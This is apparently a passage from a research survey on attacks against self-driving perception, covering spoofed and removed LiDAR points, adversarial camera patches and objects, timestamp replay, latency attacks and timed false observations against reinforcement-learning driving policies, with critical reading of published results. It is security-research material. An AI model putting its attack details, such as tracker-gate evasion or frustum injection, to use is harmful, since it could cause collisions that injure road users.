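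A more careful model would include the possibility of an attack. Suppose it assumes a 1% chance that a spoofer is active and producing a report in every frame. Five reports in a row then occur about 1% of the time on an empty road and 33% of the time with a real obstacle (0.8⁵). Their combined likelihood ratio is therefore about 33, compared with 20⁵, or 3.2 million, in the independent model. If the camera's five empty frames are also treated as one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 1/5, the final probability of an obstacle is only about 6%.

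That keeps the car from braking for the ghost, but the car also would not brake for a real truck that the camera keeps missing, because the truck produces the same reports and the same 6%. No choice of ratios can separate two situations that produce identical data, so the software needs more information, for example from radar or from a closer view as the car approaches.

### What a learned fusion network does

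With early or middle fusion, the outcome of a conflict depends on the weights that the network acquired in training. A toy version with one feature per sensor is enough to show why a network can come to rely on one modality:

score = w₁ × camera feature + w₂ × LiDAR feature

The network accepts an object if the weighted sum of its camera and LiDAR features is above 0.5. In most training examples the sensors agree, so both features are close to 1 for a real object and close to 0 otherwise. Camera and LiDAR weights of 0.4 and 0.6 then give the same correct answers as weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so only the rare examples where the sensors disagree determine the split. In 3D detection the LiDAR is usually right about where an object is, so training tends to give it more weight. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the network accepts a ghost object that only the LiDAR detects (score 0.8) and rejects a real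 truck that only the camera detects (score 0.2).

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) collects evidence of this imbalance in real networks. It compares versions of the same networks that use different sensors, using mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for object detectors, which runs from 0 to 100. BEVFusion-PKU scored 22.7 with cameras alone, 64.9 with LiDAR alone and 67.9 with both. DeepInteraction gained only 0.7 points from adding cameras to LiDAR. Random noise in the LiDAR data also harmed the fused networks much more than random noise in the images.

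Attacking the camera can work even when its feature has a small weight, if the attacker can make that feature extreme. In the toy network, a real truck sets both features to 1, for a score of 1. If a patch lowers the camera feature to −3, the score falls to 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, and the network rejects the truck even though the LiDAR measured it perfectly. Cheng and colleagues make the same argument for larger networks. If a patch changes one image feature by Δ, each fused feature i changes by wᵢΔ, where wᵢ is the weight connecting the two. One corrupted image feature can therefore affect every fused feature, including those that carry LiDAR information.

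Which sensor dominates also depends on what the camera is paired with. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers five camera-radar networks, eight kinds of image disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance. Even moderate image disturbances severely degraded both object detection and depth estimation, while the radar disturbances had less effect, particularly on detection. This comparison depends on how strong the researchers made each disturbance, but the radar in these networks did not make up for a bad image.

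### False LiDAR points that match a real car

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this conflict most directly in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They inserted up to 200 false LiDAR points into scenes from KITTI, a public dataset of street recordings, without making the points match anything in the image. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion networks they tested. The fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

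The team then placed the false points where they would match the camera image. Because a single camera doesn't measure distance, a box around a car in the image defines a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that extends from the camera through the car and beyond. False points anywhere in that region line up with the car in the image. In one example, a car 25 metres away returned 238 LiDAR points. Adding twenty false points about seven metres behind it made a fusion network report the car there instead of at its true position.

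The attacker needs only the car's approximate position and no knowledge of the victim's software. Across more than 75 million simulated cases, this "frustum attack" worked on all seven networks tested, four of which used fusion. Nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away allowed at least one successful false detection. That result assumes the attacker chooses the best distance and number of points, so it is not the success rate of a typical attempt.

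In these cases, the camera and LiDAR inputs still conflict, but in a quantity that the fusion software doesn't compare. A car 1.8 metres wide looks about 28% wider at 25 metres than at 32 metres, so its width in the image is a clue that the LiDAR distance is wrong. But the clue is weak, because a van 2.3 metres wide would look just as wide at 32 metres.

A tracker should make the attack harder by rejecting sudden jumps. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position and corrects it with each new measurement. A gate discards measurements that are too far from the prediction, given the expected error. With a typical error of half a metre in one direction, a 99% gate would accept any measurement within about 1.3 metres of the prediction. An attacker can keep each step smaller than that, and each accepted measurement shifts the next prediction towards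 the false path.

In their intersection scene, the team injected ten false clusters over two seconds, and the tracker accepted eight. It then predicted a collision just over a second away. In a motorway scene, one second of false data made the car ahead appear to accelerate away. This could lead a cruise-control system to speed up and close the gap, even though the gap had not grown.

The team also added a false object to recorded data and ran Baidu Apollo on the result. Apollo ordered an emergency stop, which the team replayed in a simulator. The physical evidence is more limited because the spoofer and the victim's LiDAR both stood still while the team moved spoofed points nearer to and farther from a target car. Cheng and colleagues attribute Apollo's weakness to the greater weight it gave to LiDAR results.

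### Missing LiDAR points that the camera can't replace

Fusion performs worse when the attacker removes an object from the LiDAR data. Cao and colleagues simulated the removal attack from *You Can't See Me* on 200 pedestrians and cars in KITTI scenes, basing the simulation on their laser experiments. The table gives the detection rates of three fusion systems at their default thresholds, before and after the attack removed LiDAR points across part of the view.

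| Fusion system | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, 4° removed | Cars, no attack | Cars, 15° removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 72% | 8% |
| AVOD | 80% | 4% | 82% | 6% |
| Autoware late fusion | 63% | 4% | 44% | 1% |

The paper reports that detection fell by 43 to 76 percentage points. The low end is Frustum-ConvNet's average for pedestrians over many overlap thresholds, and the high end is AVOD's result at the default threshold. Four degrees was only half the width needed to cover a pedestrian completely. Autoware's result for cars needs some caution because Autoware missed more than half of them before the attack began.

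The cameras worked normally throughout, but they didn't help. Frustum-ConvNet uses the camera to choose a region and then fits a 3D box to the LiDAR points inside it. When those points are gone, the camera still identifies the correct region, but the model has nothing to fit a box to. Autoware's overlap test failed shortly before the attack removed the last points, because the remaining LiDAR cluster no longer covered enough of the camera's box to count as a match.

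A later version, Autoware Universe, has a similar weakness. *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, a 2025 conference poster by Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, describes how Autoware Universe projects LiDAR clusters onto the image and keeps only those that overlap with a camera detection. The camera therefore can't add an object that is missing from the LiDAR data. The team simulated an attack that erased parked cars from the LiDAR data, using removal probabilities from the road experiments of Sato and colleagues. The simulated vehicle hit the parked car in all five runs with LiDAR alone and in all five runs with each of two camera-LiDAR configurations.

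Five runs are too few to estimate a collision rate precisely, but the design explains the result. If an object can enter the list only through the LiDAR, even a perfect camera makes no difference once the object's LiDAR points are gone. The same veto should help against ghost objects, although Autoware Universe also adds objects from a separate LiDAR network, which might let some through.

### Camera patches that override the LiDAR

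Cheng and colleagues changed only the images, not the LiDAR data. They tested six fusion networks on scenes from nuScenes, another public driving dataset. Their printed patches were white-box attacks.

All six networks received both camera and LiDAR data, but a patch on the road affected them very differently, so fusion design clearly mattered. BEVFusion-PKU's mAP fell from 82.4 to 35.3 and BEVFusion-MIT's from 88.6 to 55.3, as nearby pedestrians and vehicles disappeared from the output. The mAP of the other four changed by at most 1.2 points. One possible reason is that the two BEVFusion networks start detection from fused features, which a patch can corrupt across the scene, while at least two of the others start from LiDAR features.

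A patch attached to the target worked on every network. The average detection score for the target fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 needed to count as a detection, while other objects were almost unaffected. The fusion networks lost an average of 79% of their score for the target, compared with 90% for a camera-only network under the same kind of attack, so LiDAR data reduced the effect only a little.

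The team also photographed people with and without a real patch on a closed road and replaced images in 30 recorded frames with the photographs. The average score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data came from the original recordings, so the experiment tested a physical patch but not a complete car.

### Making both sensors agree on a falsehood

An attacker who can deceive both sensors removes the conflict between them. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, did this with a simulated object on a vehicle's roof. They optimised its shape and colours together and rendered it consistently in the images and the point clouds. A single object, designed for a whole dataset, could hide many different vehicles from a fusion detector.

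Optimising the object against only the image part of the network produced a strong attack, while optimising it against only the LiDAR part produced a weak one. In this case, adding camera input improved the detector's normal performance but made it easier to attack than a detector using LiDAR alone. The object could also produce false vehicles far away, because the network projects image features into 3D and can attach them to LiDAR points at the wrong distance.

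In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors by changing only an object's shape. They adjusted the surface of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until the fusion software in Apollo or Autoware no longer detected it. Changing the shape alters both the laser echoes and the shading in the image, so the attacker doesn't need to synchronise two devices. The objects evaded detection more than 90% of the time in scenes based on KITTI. The attack is white-box, meaning it requires knowledge of the fusion algorithm's internals, but objects designed for one algorithm also fooled another about 75% of the time.

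The team printed the objects and tested them with real sensors. In 107 of 108 frames, a LiDAR on a vehicle failed to detect the object. In a miniature setup, the object evaded both camera and LiDAR at 85% to 90% of the positions tested. In a simulator, an Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. These results are strong evidence that two sensors can fail at once, although the team did not drive a full-size self-driving car at a printed object.

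Creating a phantom object in both sensors is harder, because the false image and the false points have to appear in the same place at nearly the same time. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, propose fooling the camera with an infrared projector and the LiDAR with injected signals. They simulated the result by pasting cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI scenes, each as an image patch with a matching cluster of LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

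The 85.5% figure is weak evidence of how often a physical attack would work, because the study assumes that both projections succeed and stay aligned. It also doesn't show how much the attack depends on the camera and LiDAR agreeing, since the study reports no results for fake LiDAR points or image patches alone. Fake LiDAR points without a matching image might have worked nearly as well, because the detector builds on PointPillars, a network originally designed for LiDAR alone.

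Mirrors may be a simpler way to make the sensors agree on a false object. An ordinary mirror reflects visible light as well as LiDAR pulses, so the camera may show the same reflected object in roughly the same direction. This could weaken fusion, which *Seeing is Deceiving* lists among the possible defences against mirror attacks on LiDAR.

### When fusion protects and when it doesn't

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fusion significantly hinders attacks on a single sensor, while Cheng and colleagues call it "not enough". Both can be right because they consider different attackers, and because the same fusion rule can block fake objects while making real ones easier to hide.

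Suppose an attacker targets both sensors and has an independent 50% chance of fooling each one. If the system reports an object only when both sensors detect it, the attacker must fool both to create a fake object, which happens 25% of the time. To hide a real truck, the attacker needs to fool at least one, which happens 75% of the time. If detection by either sensor is enough, the chances are 75% for the fake object and 25% for hiding the truck. A single sensor would give 50% in both cases, so each rule protects better against one attack and worse against the other.

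The attacker's ability matters just as much. Fusion works well against an attacker who can add LiDAR points but ignores the camera, as the results below 5% show. It works much less well once the attacker lines the points up with a real car, which requires a better position but no inside knowledge. Camera patches and altered objects require access to the victim's network or a similar one. Some fusion designs resist road patches almost completely, but none in these studies withstood a patch on the target itself.

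The evidence that fusion protects a car on the road is strongest for attacks that add crude fake objects and weakest for attacks that hide real ones. Most of the measurements come from detectors running on recorded scenes, and the weights and rules inside commercial robotaxis are not public. Researchers are developing fusion methods with mathematical guarantees, but none of the systems above had such guarantees.

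Late fusion makes a conflict visible, but Cheng and colleagues point out that detecting it doesn't show which sensor to trust. The car can sometimes delay that decision by braking gently. At 15 metres per second, one second of braking at 2 metres per second squared lowers its speed to 13 metres per second and cuts the distance for a firm stop from 22.5 metres to about 17. During that second, the sensors deliver ten more frames from a closer position. However, this response also lets anyone who can make the sensors disagree slow the car down.

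## Why can genuine but outdated sensor data cause a crash?

A working camera and LiDAR can disagree if the software combines data from different moments. At 54 km/h, a car gets 1.5 metres closer to a stopped truck every tenth of a second. A LiDAR scan that is half a second old therefore places the truck 7.5 metres too far away, although every point in the scan was accurate when it was recorded.

### How software pairs images with scans

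Cameras and LiDARs run at different rates, so the timestamp check described earlier works on a queue of recent messages from each sensor. The software pairs the two messages with the closest timestamps if the gap between them is within a set tolerance. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) typically used a tolerance of 0.1 seconds in its test network. A tighter tolerance would allow less error, but the software would find fewer pairs whenever messages arrive irregularly.

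Even an accurate timestamp only approximates when the points in a LiDAR scan were recorded. A rotating LiDAR may take a tenth of a second to complete a scan, so it records the points on the car's left and right at different moments. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a driving dataset, accounts for this by matching each camera to the part of the scan within its view. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) describes a roadside installation whose three cameras lined up best with the LiDAR at offsets of 30, 50 and 65 milliseconds. Ignoring the largest offset would misplace a car passing at 54 km/h by about a metre.

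A fault can also make a sensor deliver old data. The test toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a LiDAR that freezes and repeats its last good frame, and one that delivers frames after a delay. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), the accuracy of fusion networks fell roughly in proportion to the share of stuck frames.

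### When the timestamp is wrong

Shahriar and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker causes such delays on purpose, in an attack they call DejaVu. They describe each message by two times: t_act, when the sensor actually captured the data, and t_pre, when the timestamp implies it did. A camera image and a LiDAR scan then have two different misalignments:

reported misalignment = |t_pre(camera) − t_pre(LiDAR)|

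true misalignment = |t_act(camera) − t_act(LiDAR)|

The software that pairs camera images with LiDAR scans can compare only their timestamps, not the times they were actually captured. Suppose the camera captures an image at 10.0 seconds, and an attacker supplies a LiDAR scan from 9.5 seconds with a timestamp of 10.0. The software accepts the pair because the timestamps match, even though the scan is half a second older than the image.

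The false timestamp does more harm than the age of the data. With the correct timestamp, the software could reject the scan or correct it for motion by shifting the truck's measured position 7.5 metres closer. The false timestamp marks the old scan as current, so the software has no basis for doing either.

An earlier version of the paper, *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, sets out three assumptions behind timestamp pairing. The clocks on the car's computers must agree, each sensor's computer must label its data correctly, and the middleware must deliver current messages from their real senders. The pairing can fail if any one of these assumptions is broken. If a clock is wrong, even a sensor that works properly produces wrong timestamps. If a sensor's computer is compromised, it can put false times on genuine data. And if the middleware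 doesn't check who sent a message, another program can pass off old scans as new ones.

Data that arrives on time can cause the same problem if its timestamp is wrong. The team replayed KITTI recordings on a small network built with automotive Ethernet hardware and shifted the timestamps of some LiDAR messages by five seconds. The software then paired current LiDAR data with camera images from the wrong moments.

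All of this requires access to the car's computer network, but no knowledge of the neural network. The team says an attacker might get in through a physical connection, a flaw in an internet-connected system, or hardware or software tampered with in the supply chain. An attacker can hold back an encrypted message without being able to read it, but signed timestamps would make relabelling harder. Someone with this much access might also be able to interfere with the car more directly, so the main advantage of a delay is that it is hard to notice.

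### What a one-frame delay does to detection

Shahriar and colleagues tested three fusion networks with one or both data streams delayed by up to five frames. MVXNet and BEVFusion detect objects, while MMF-JDT also tracks them. They ran MVXNet and MMF-JDT on KITTI recordings and BEVFusion on nuScenes. The table shows the networks' scores for cars.

| Delay | MVXNet, detection (mAP) | BEVFusion, detection (mAP) | MMF-JDT, tracking accuracy |
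|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Camera, 1 frame | 84.1 | 82.2 | 72.4 |
| Camera, 3 frames | 84.0 | 82.2 | 22.1 |
| LiDAR, 1 frame | 9.7 | 30.5 | 80.9 |
| LiDAR, 3 frames | 1.9 | 30.5 | 81.3 |
| Both, 1 frame | 9.7 | 9.6 | 81.9 |
| Both, 3 frames | 1.9 | 9.6 | 81.3 |

Delaying the LiDAR data by a single frame removed most of MVXNet's score, while delaying the camera data barely changed it. This fits the earlier evidence that fusion detectors rely on LiDAR for an object's position. The score also depends on whether each box is in the right place, so a score of 9.7 doesn't mean that the network stopped detecting most of the cars.

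If a box of length L is displaced lengthwise by a distance s, its overlap with the true box is

IoU = (L − s) / (L + s)

For a 4-metre car displaced by 1 metre, the overlap is 0.6. If the scoring rule requires at least 0.7, the box counts as a false detection and the real car counts as missed, even though the network found it. Even a 71-centimetre displacement would fail this rule. KITTI has about ten frames per second, so at 54 km/h a one-frame delay displaces a parked car by 1.5 metres and reduces the overlap to 0.45. The paper doesn't state its threshold, so 0.7 is only an example, but a box displaced by 1.5 metres would also fail at 0.5.

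The team's pictures and its scores for equal delays both support this explanation. With the LiDAR five frames late, most predicted boxes moved towards the cars' earlier positions, although some cars disappeared from the output. When both streams were one frame late, the sensors agreed with each other, yet MVXNet still scored only 9.7. That low score therefore came from comparing an old scene with the cars' current positions, which can happen without a conflict between the sensors.

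BEVFusion did better when its camera and LiDAR data conflicted than when they agreed but were both out of date. It scored 30.5 when only the LiDAR data was late and 9.6 when both were late, so the current image helped.

Displacement alone doesn't explain how much a delay lowers detection scores. With a one-frame LiDAR delay, MVXNet's score for pedestrians fell from 87.6 to 34.2, a smaller drop than for cars. A pedestrian's box is less than a metre long, so the same displacement should lower the score more for pedestrians than for cars. Perhaps the recording car was moving slowly near pedestrians, or the scoring was more lenient for them.

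The BEVFusion results are harder to interpret. Annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, but its LiDAR scans more often, so a one-frame delay may last up to 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.1 in KITTI. A car travelling at 54 km/h moves 7.5 metres in half a second. nuScenes also normally matches boxes by the distance between their centres, so the overlap calculation doesn't apply. The score stayed at 30.5 whether the LiDAR was one frame late or five. A longer delay should displace slow-moving cars more and lower the score further, and the team doesn't explain why it didn't.

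### Why the tracking results look different

Tracking accuracy counts three kinds of error: missed objects, false objects and identity switches, in which the tracker confuses one object with another. The standard formula, scaled to 100, is

accuracy = 100 × (1 − (missed + false + switches) / true objects)

In this test the camera mattered most. When the camera data arrived three frames late, accuracy fell from 82.1 to 22.1 and identity switches rose from 10 to 78. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking relies on detail in camera images to recognise the same car from frame to frame, and that it does not need 3D positions as precise as detection does.

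Yet tracking accuracy was still 80.9 when both streams were five frames late. In that half second, a car travelling at 54 km/h moves 7.5 metres relative to a parked car. If the scoring had used the cars' current positions, accuracy should have dropped sharply, as it did for detection. The tracking test therefore probably compared the output with positions from a delayed frame, although the paper doesn't say which frame it used.

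If so, the result shows that this tracker works well when its inputs match each other, not that a car can drive safely on data half a second old. The detection and tracking scores would also measure different things, which would weaken the paper's conclusion that detection depends on LiDAR and tracking on the camera. Random delays of up to five frames in both streams, which break the match between them, did reduce tracking accuracy to 32.4.

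Other trackers show the opposite pattern. In *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023), a LiDAR delay of 0.3 seconds cut the robustness scores of two fusion trackers, JMODT and DFMOT, by nearly 60%, while the same delay in camera data cut them by only 10% to 20%. Which delay does more harm seems to depend on the tracker and how researchers score it.

### From a wrong position to a collision

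A detection score is a poor predictor of whether the car will crash. Suppose the planner aims to stop five metres short of the truck. With the braking figures used earlier, it must command braking when the truck is 35 metres away. The results below assume that the planner relies on delayed LiDAR data and that nothing corrects the distance.

| LiDAR delay | Real distance when the car orders braking | Result |
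|---|---|---|
| None | 35 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 1 frame (0.1 s) | 33.5 m | Stops 3.5 m short |
| 3 frames (0.3 s) | 30.5 m | Stops 0.5 m short |
| 5 frames (0.5 s) | 27.5 m | Hits the truck at 18 km/h |
| 10 frames (1 s) | 20 m | Hits the truck at 36 km/h |

The one-frame delay that ruined MVXNet's score reduces the safety margin by only 1.5 metres. A longer delay can cause a crash even if the network perfectly detects every object in the old data.

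Old LiDAR data is more dangerous when something has entered the scene since it was captured, because the data doesn't show that object at all. Shahriar and colleagues tested Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo by replaying earlier LiDAR scans with current timestamps. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at an intersection and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. Old scans also caused the car's estimated position to drift, and the car left its lane and hit the kerb.

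These runs are good evidence that outdated LiDAR data can cause a crash in a complete driving system. They are weaker evidence about sensor fusion, because the simulated car had three LiDARs but only one camera, used for traffic lights. Its object detection relied mainly on LiDAR, so there was little camera evidence to contradict the old scans. The team also describes individual scenarios without giving a collision rate.

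The paper acknowledges that the attack hasn't been tested on a physical vehicle. An attacker would need detailed knowledge of the car's sensors and network, and irregular network delays could make the timing harder to control. The paper also notes that real-time systems often run at higher frame rates than these datasets. At 30 frames per second, a one-frame delay at 54 km/h corresponds to only half a metre of travel.

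The same group's detector for these attacks, described in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, compares the content of the two streams. Other researchers have tested delayed inputs on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, where the delays directly affect steering and throttle.

### Slowing down the software

An attacker can also make current data outdated by slowing down the software that processes it. The attacker does not need access to the car's network if a pattern in the camera's view can create enough extra work for that software.

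Many detectors first generate many overlapping boxes, then compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. A thousand boxes make about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. The tracker then compares each remaining detection with every object it is following. Because it keeps unmatched objects for a while in case they reappear, brief false detections can accumulate and slow the processing of later frames.

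*SlowTrack* (2023) exploited both stages by altering digital images and reported a 95% crash rate, but left open whether the attack would work in the physical world. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SlowPerception*, then projected patterns onto surfaces in a car park and filmed them from the viewpoint of a passing car. When they ran the videos through a detector and three trackers, processing took an average of 2.5 seconds. A car at 54 km/h travels 37.5 metres in that time. Tracking accounted for 99% of the delay, with an average of about 1,900 objects in the tracker's memory.

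The paper's headline success rate of 97% combines collisions during lane changes (93% on average across three speeds) with failures to obey a stop sign (100%). The team ran ten simulations for each speed, adding the measured delay to the simulator, and didn't test a real self-driving car. The attack also requires knowledge of the detector. A pattern designed for one version of the YOLO detector caused almost no delay in two older versions until the team included those versions in the design process.

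Later measurements suggest that the delay depends heavily on the software and hardware. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, report that the SlowTrack attack increased tracking time on an embedded computer from about 3 to 140 milliseconds. In 140 milliseconds, a car at 54 km/h travels about two metres. Their survey also describes an independent evaluation of four attacks on duplicate removal. None of the four transferred to other YOLO versions or model sizes. The evaluators concluded that if a graphics processor removes the duplicates, these attacks can't create enough boxes to cause a 100-millisecond delay. They didn't test attacks on trackers, which caused nearly all the delay in *SlowPerception*.

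Some newer detectors don't need to remove duplicates, but an attacker can still overload their trackers. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested three such detectors on an embedded computer, using white-box changes to the digital image. With changes too small for a person to see, a system using the ByteTrack tracker took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as normal but still processed every frame within its 33-millisecond deadline. When the team allowed changes four times as large, one combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

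Attackers may find it easier to delay processing in cars that share sensor data with one another. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe CP-FREEZER, an attack that used manipulated messages between vehicles to raise processing time above three seconds per frame. It succeeded in every trial on a real vehicle testbed.

Unlike DejaVu, a latency attack leaves the original timestamps intact, so the car can in principle detect the delay and slow down. Software can also limit how many detections reach the tracker. In *TrackFlood*, such a limit largely restored normal processing speed, but it also discarded a significant number of detections from unattacked images.

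## What do spoofed and replayed inputs do to reinforcement-learning driving policies?

Researchers measure the harm that false inputs do to a reinforcement-learning (RL) policy by tampering with what it receives as it drives in a simulator and counting the crashes. In the most direct test of replayed data so far, Xiong and Chang's Split Temporal Adversary (STA) attack raised a PPO policy's collision rate from 6.8% to 35.6%, although every image and speed reading the policy received was genuine.

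### How the attack chooses its moments

STA keeps a history buffer of the victim's last ten observations, each consisting of a camera image and numbers for speed and waypoints. To attack, STA replaces either the image or the numbers with those from ten steps earlier and leaves the other part current. At step 40, for example, the policy might receive the image from step 30 with the speed from step 40.

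At ten steps per second, that image would be one second old, and at 54 km/h it would misplace a stopped truck by 15 metres, as a late LiDAR scan would. Delaying the numbers has a different effect, which depends on whether the car is speeding up or slowing down. If the car has just accelerated from 12 to 15 metres per second, the policy still receives the lower speed, at which firm braking takes 14.4 metres, when the car actually needs 22.5. While the car is braking, the delayed speed is too high, which should make the policy more cautious.

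STA makes these two decisions separately at every step, hence the word "split". One output of its neural network determines whether to attack, and another selects the image or the numbers as the target. The network receives the current observation, the action the victim would take if STA did nothing, and the remaining attack budget. The budget allows 30 attacks in an episode of at most 50 steps, and each attack changes the data for one step.

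Xiong and Chang trained the attacking network with PPO for 800,000 steps while the victim stayed fixed. The network earned a reward only when the car crashed during an attack or soon after one. The choice between image and numbers has no effect when there is no attack, so training adjusted that choice only at steps where STA attacked. Training episodes also ended soon after the budget ran out, because the network could learn nothing from the rest of the drive.

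This black-box attack takes 800,000 steps of practice, which is at least 16,000 drives at 50 steps per episode and almost twice the PPO victim's own training. A real attacker would need a copy of the policy and a good simulator to practise in. The attacker would also have to, within a single step, work out what the policy would do with the true data and then decide whether to replace that data.

### Collision rates under delayed and altered inputs

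Xiong and Chang ran the tests in Town02, one of the CARLA simulator's maps, with dense traffic and clear weather. They ran 50 episodes with each of five random seeds. They attacked PPO and SAC policies, a driving policy based on a vision-language model, and their own reimplementation of DARRL, a policy trained to withstand false observations.

They compared STA with three other attacks. Two applied the same ten-step delay at random moments, either to one random part of the observation or to both parts. The third was a learned attacker that, like STA, chose when to attack, but it altered the camera's pixels using projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD adjusts an input in many tiny steps, each in the direction that most changes the network's output. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

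| Victim | No attack | Random delay, one part | Random delay, both parts | Altered pixels | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 35.6% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Vision-language policy | 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 62% |

Random delays had little effect, even though they used nearly the whole budget of 30 attacks. The PPO policy crashed slightly less often with one part randomly delayed than with no attack, probably by chance. A policy can evidently recover from many stale readings if they arrive at harmless moments.

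STA did the most damage to PPO and used fewer attacks, an average of 24.2 per episode compared with 29.4 for the pixel attack. Part of that difference arises because a crash ends the episode. If STA used all 30 attacks in every episode that did not end in a crash, it must have used about 14 on average in those that did. Against SAC, its lead over the pixel attack is too small to show that either attack is stronger.

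The order was reversed for DARRL, which crashed in 32.2% of episodes with altered pixels and 18.6% under STA. The same pixel attack made the ordinary policies crash in 16.8% of episodes. This is surprising for a policy trained to withstand false observations, and the reimplementation may differ from the original. Altered pixels had no measurable effect on the vision-language policy, but well-timed delays had a very large one. Testing DARRL only with delays, or the vision-language policy only with altered pixels, would have missed that policy's main weakness.

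Xiong and Chang attribute the crashes to the mismatch between the two parts of the observation, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect. In the random tests, delaying both parts harmed all three RL policies more than delaying one. Two parts that are equally old agree with each other, so the age of the data seems to matter too. The study doesn't include a learned attack that delays both parts together, which would show how much the mismatch adds. Against the vision-language policy, STA delayed only the camera images because the text instruction stays the same throughout an episode, so the 62% result came from old images and good timing.

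Some of the published figures also need checking. The rates of 18.2%, 18.6% and 32.2% don't correspond to a whole number of crashes in 250 episodes. In the vision-language test, the variances for the number of attacks are almost identical to those in the PPO test, and one accompanies an average equal to the maximum of 30. The large effect on PPO doesn't depend on these details, but the test that produced the 62% figure needs to be repeated.

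### When three false readings are enough

STA could tamper with more than half the steps in an episode. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, used far fewer attacks. It tested policies on an unprotected left turn, in which the car must cross traffic at a junction without signals. The turn is dangerous only for the few seconds the car is crossing, so attacks at other times are mostly wasted.

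They write the false observation as

s′ₜ = sₜ + xₜδₜ, with x₁ + x₂ + … ≤ Γ

where sₜ is the true observation at step t and δₜ is a small change to it. The switch xₜ is 1 when the attacker acts and 0 otherwise, and Γ is the attack budget. At each step, a network trained with PPO sets the switch and picks a "lure", the action it wants the car to take. A separate method then looks for a change δₜ that makes the victim choose the lure. One such method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every input number by the same small amount, up or down, whichever moves the victim's output closer to the lure.

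Fan and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for causing collisions. If its reward had been the negative of the victim's, the attacker could have done well just by slowing the car, because the victim earns reward for speed. Under their attack, the car kept its normal speed or went slightly faster, while random interference slowed it down.

The table gives collision rates over 100 episodes of at most 30 steps, with the average number of attacks per episode in brackets. FGSM generated all the false observations in the table. TD3 is an algorithm related to SAC, and FNI-RL is a method designed for safer driving. In the last column, the attacker replaces the policy's action and leaves its observations unchanged.

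| Victim | No attack | Random lures | Learned lures, every step | Learned lures, chosen steps | Direct control of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) | 100% (1.6) |
| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) | 100% (3.9) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) | 94% (1.9) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) | 94% (2.8) |

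Two or three well-timed false observations caused almost as many crashes as tampering at every step. Allowing ten attacks instead of five raised FNI-RL's collision rate from 86% to 94%, though the attacker still used only about three. Traffic density made more difference than the attack limit, with the attack on FNI-RL succeeding 64% of the time in light traffic and 96% in dense traffic, presumably because a badly timed turn is harmless when nothing is coming.

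These collision rates are far higher than STA's, with about a tenth of the attacks. But Fan and colleagues' attacker can make any small change to the observation and so choose what the car does next, whereas STA can only replay observations the policy has already seen. The left turn also puts the car in front of oncoming traffic in every episode, and the car can't steer away because the policy controls only acceleration and braking.

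The attacked policies were also easy targets, since each trained for only 12,000 steps and the TD3 policy crashed in a fifth of its drives with no attack. Their inputs were numbers giving the car's own speed and heading and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, rather than camera or LiDAR data. An attacker without access to the driving computer would have to fool the whole perception system into shifting those numbers by exactly the right amount. Fan and colleagues call the attack black-box, but FGSM normally uses the attacked network's gradients, which an outsider doesn't have.

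A tight attack budget also makes an attacker hard to train, because it gets few chances to attack and most attempts earn no reward. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) address this problem in *Sharpening the Spear* by training an "expert" network to imitate recorded successful attacks, then penalising the new attacker for straying too far from the expert. The penalty shrinks as the attacker improves, since the expert may be wrong in unfamiliar traffic. They report higher collision rates and steadier training than with earlier methods.

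Given this result, a low collision rate in any of these tests can mean either that the policy is robust or that the attacker failed to learn. SAC's 18.2% collision rate under STA therefore reflects only one trained attacker, and a better one might make the same policy crash more often.

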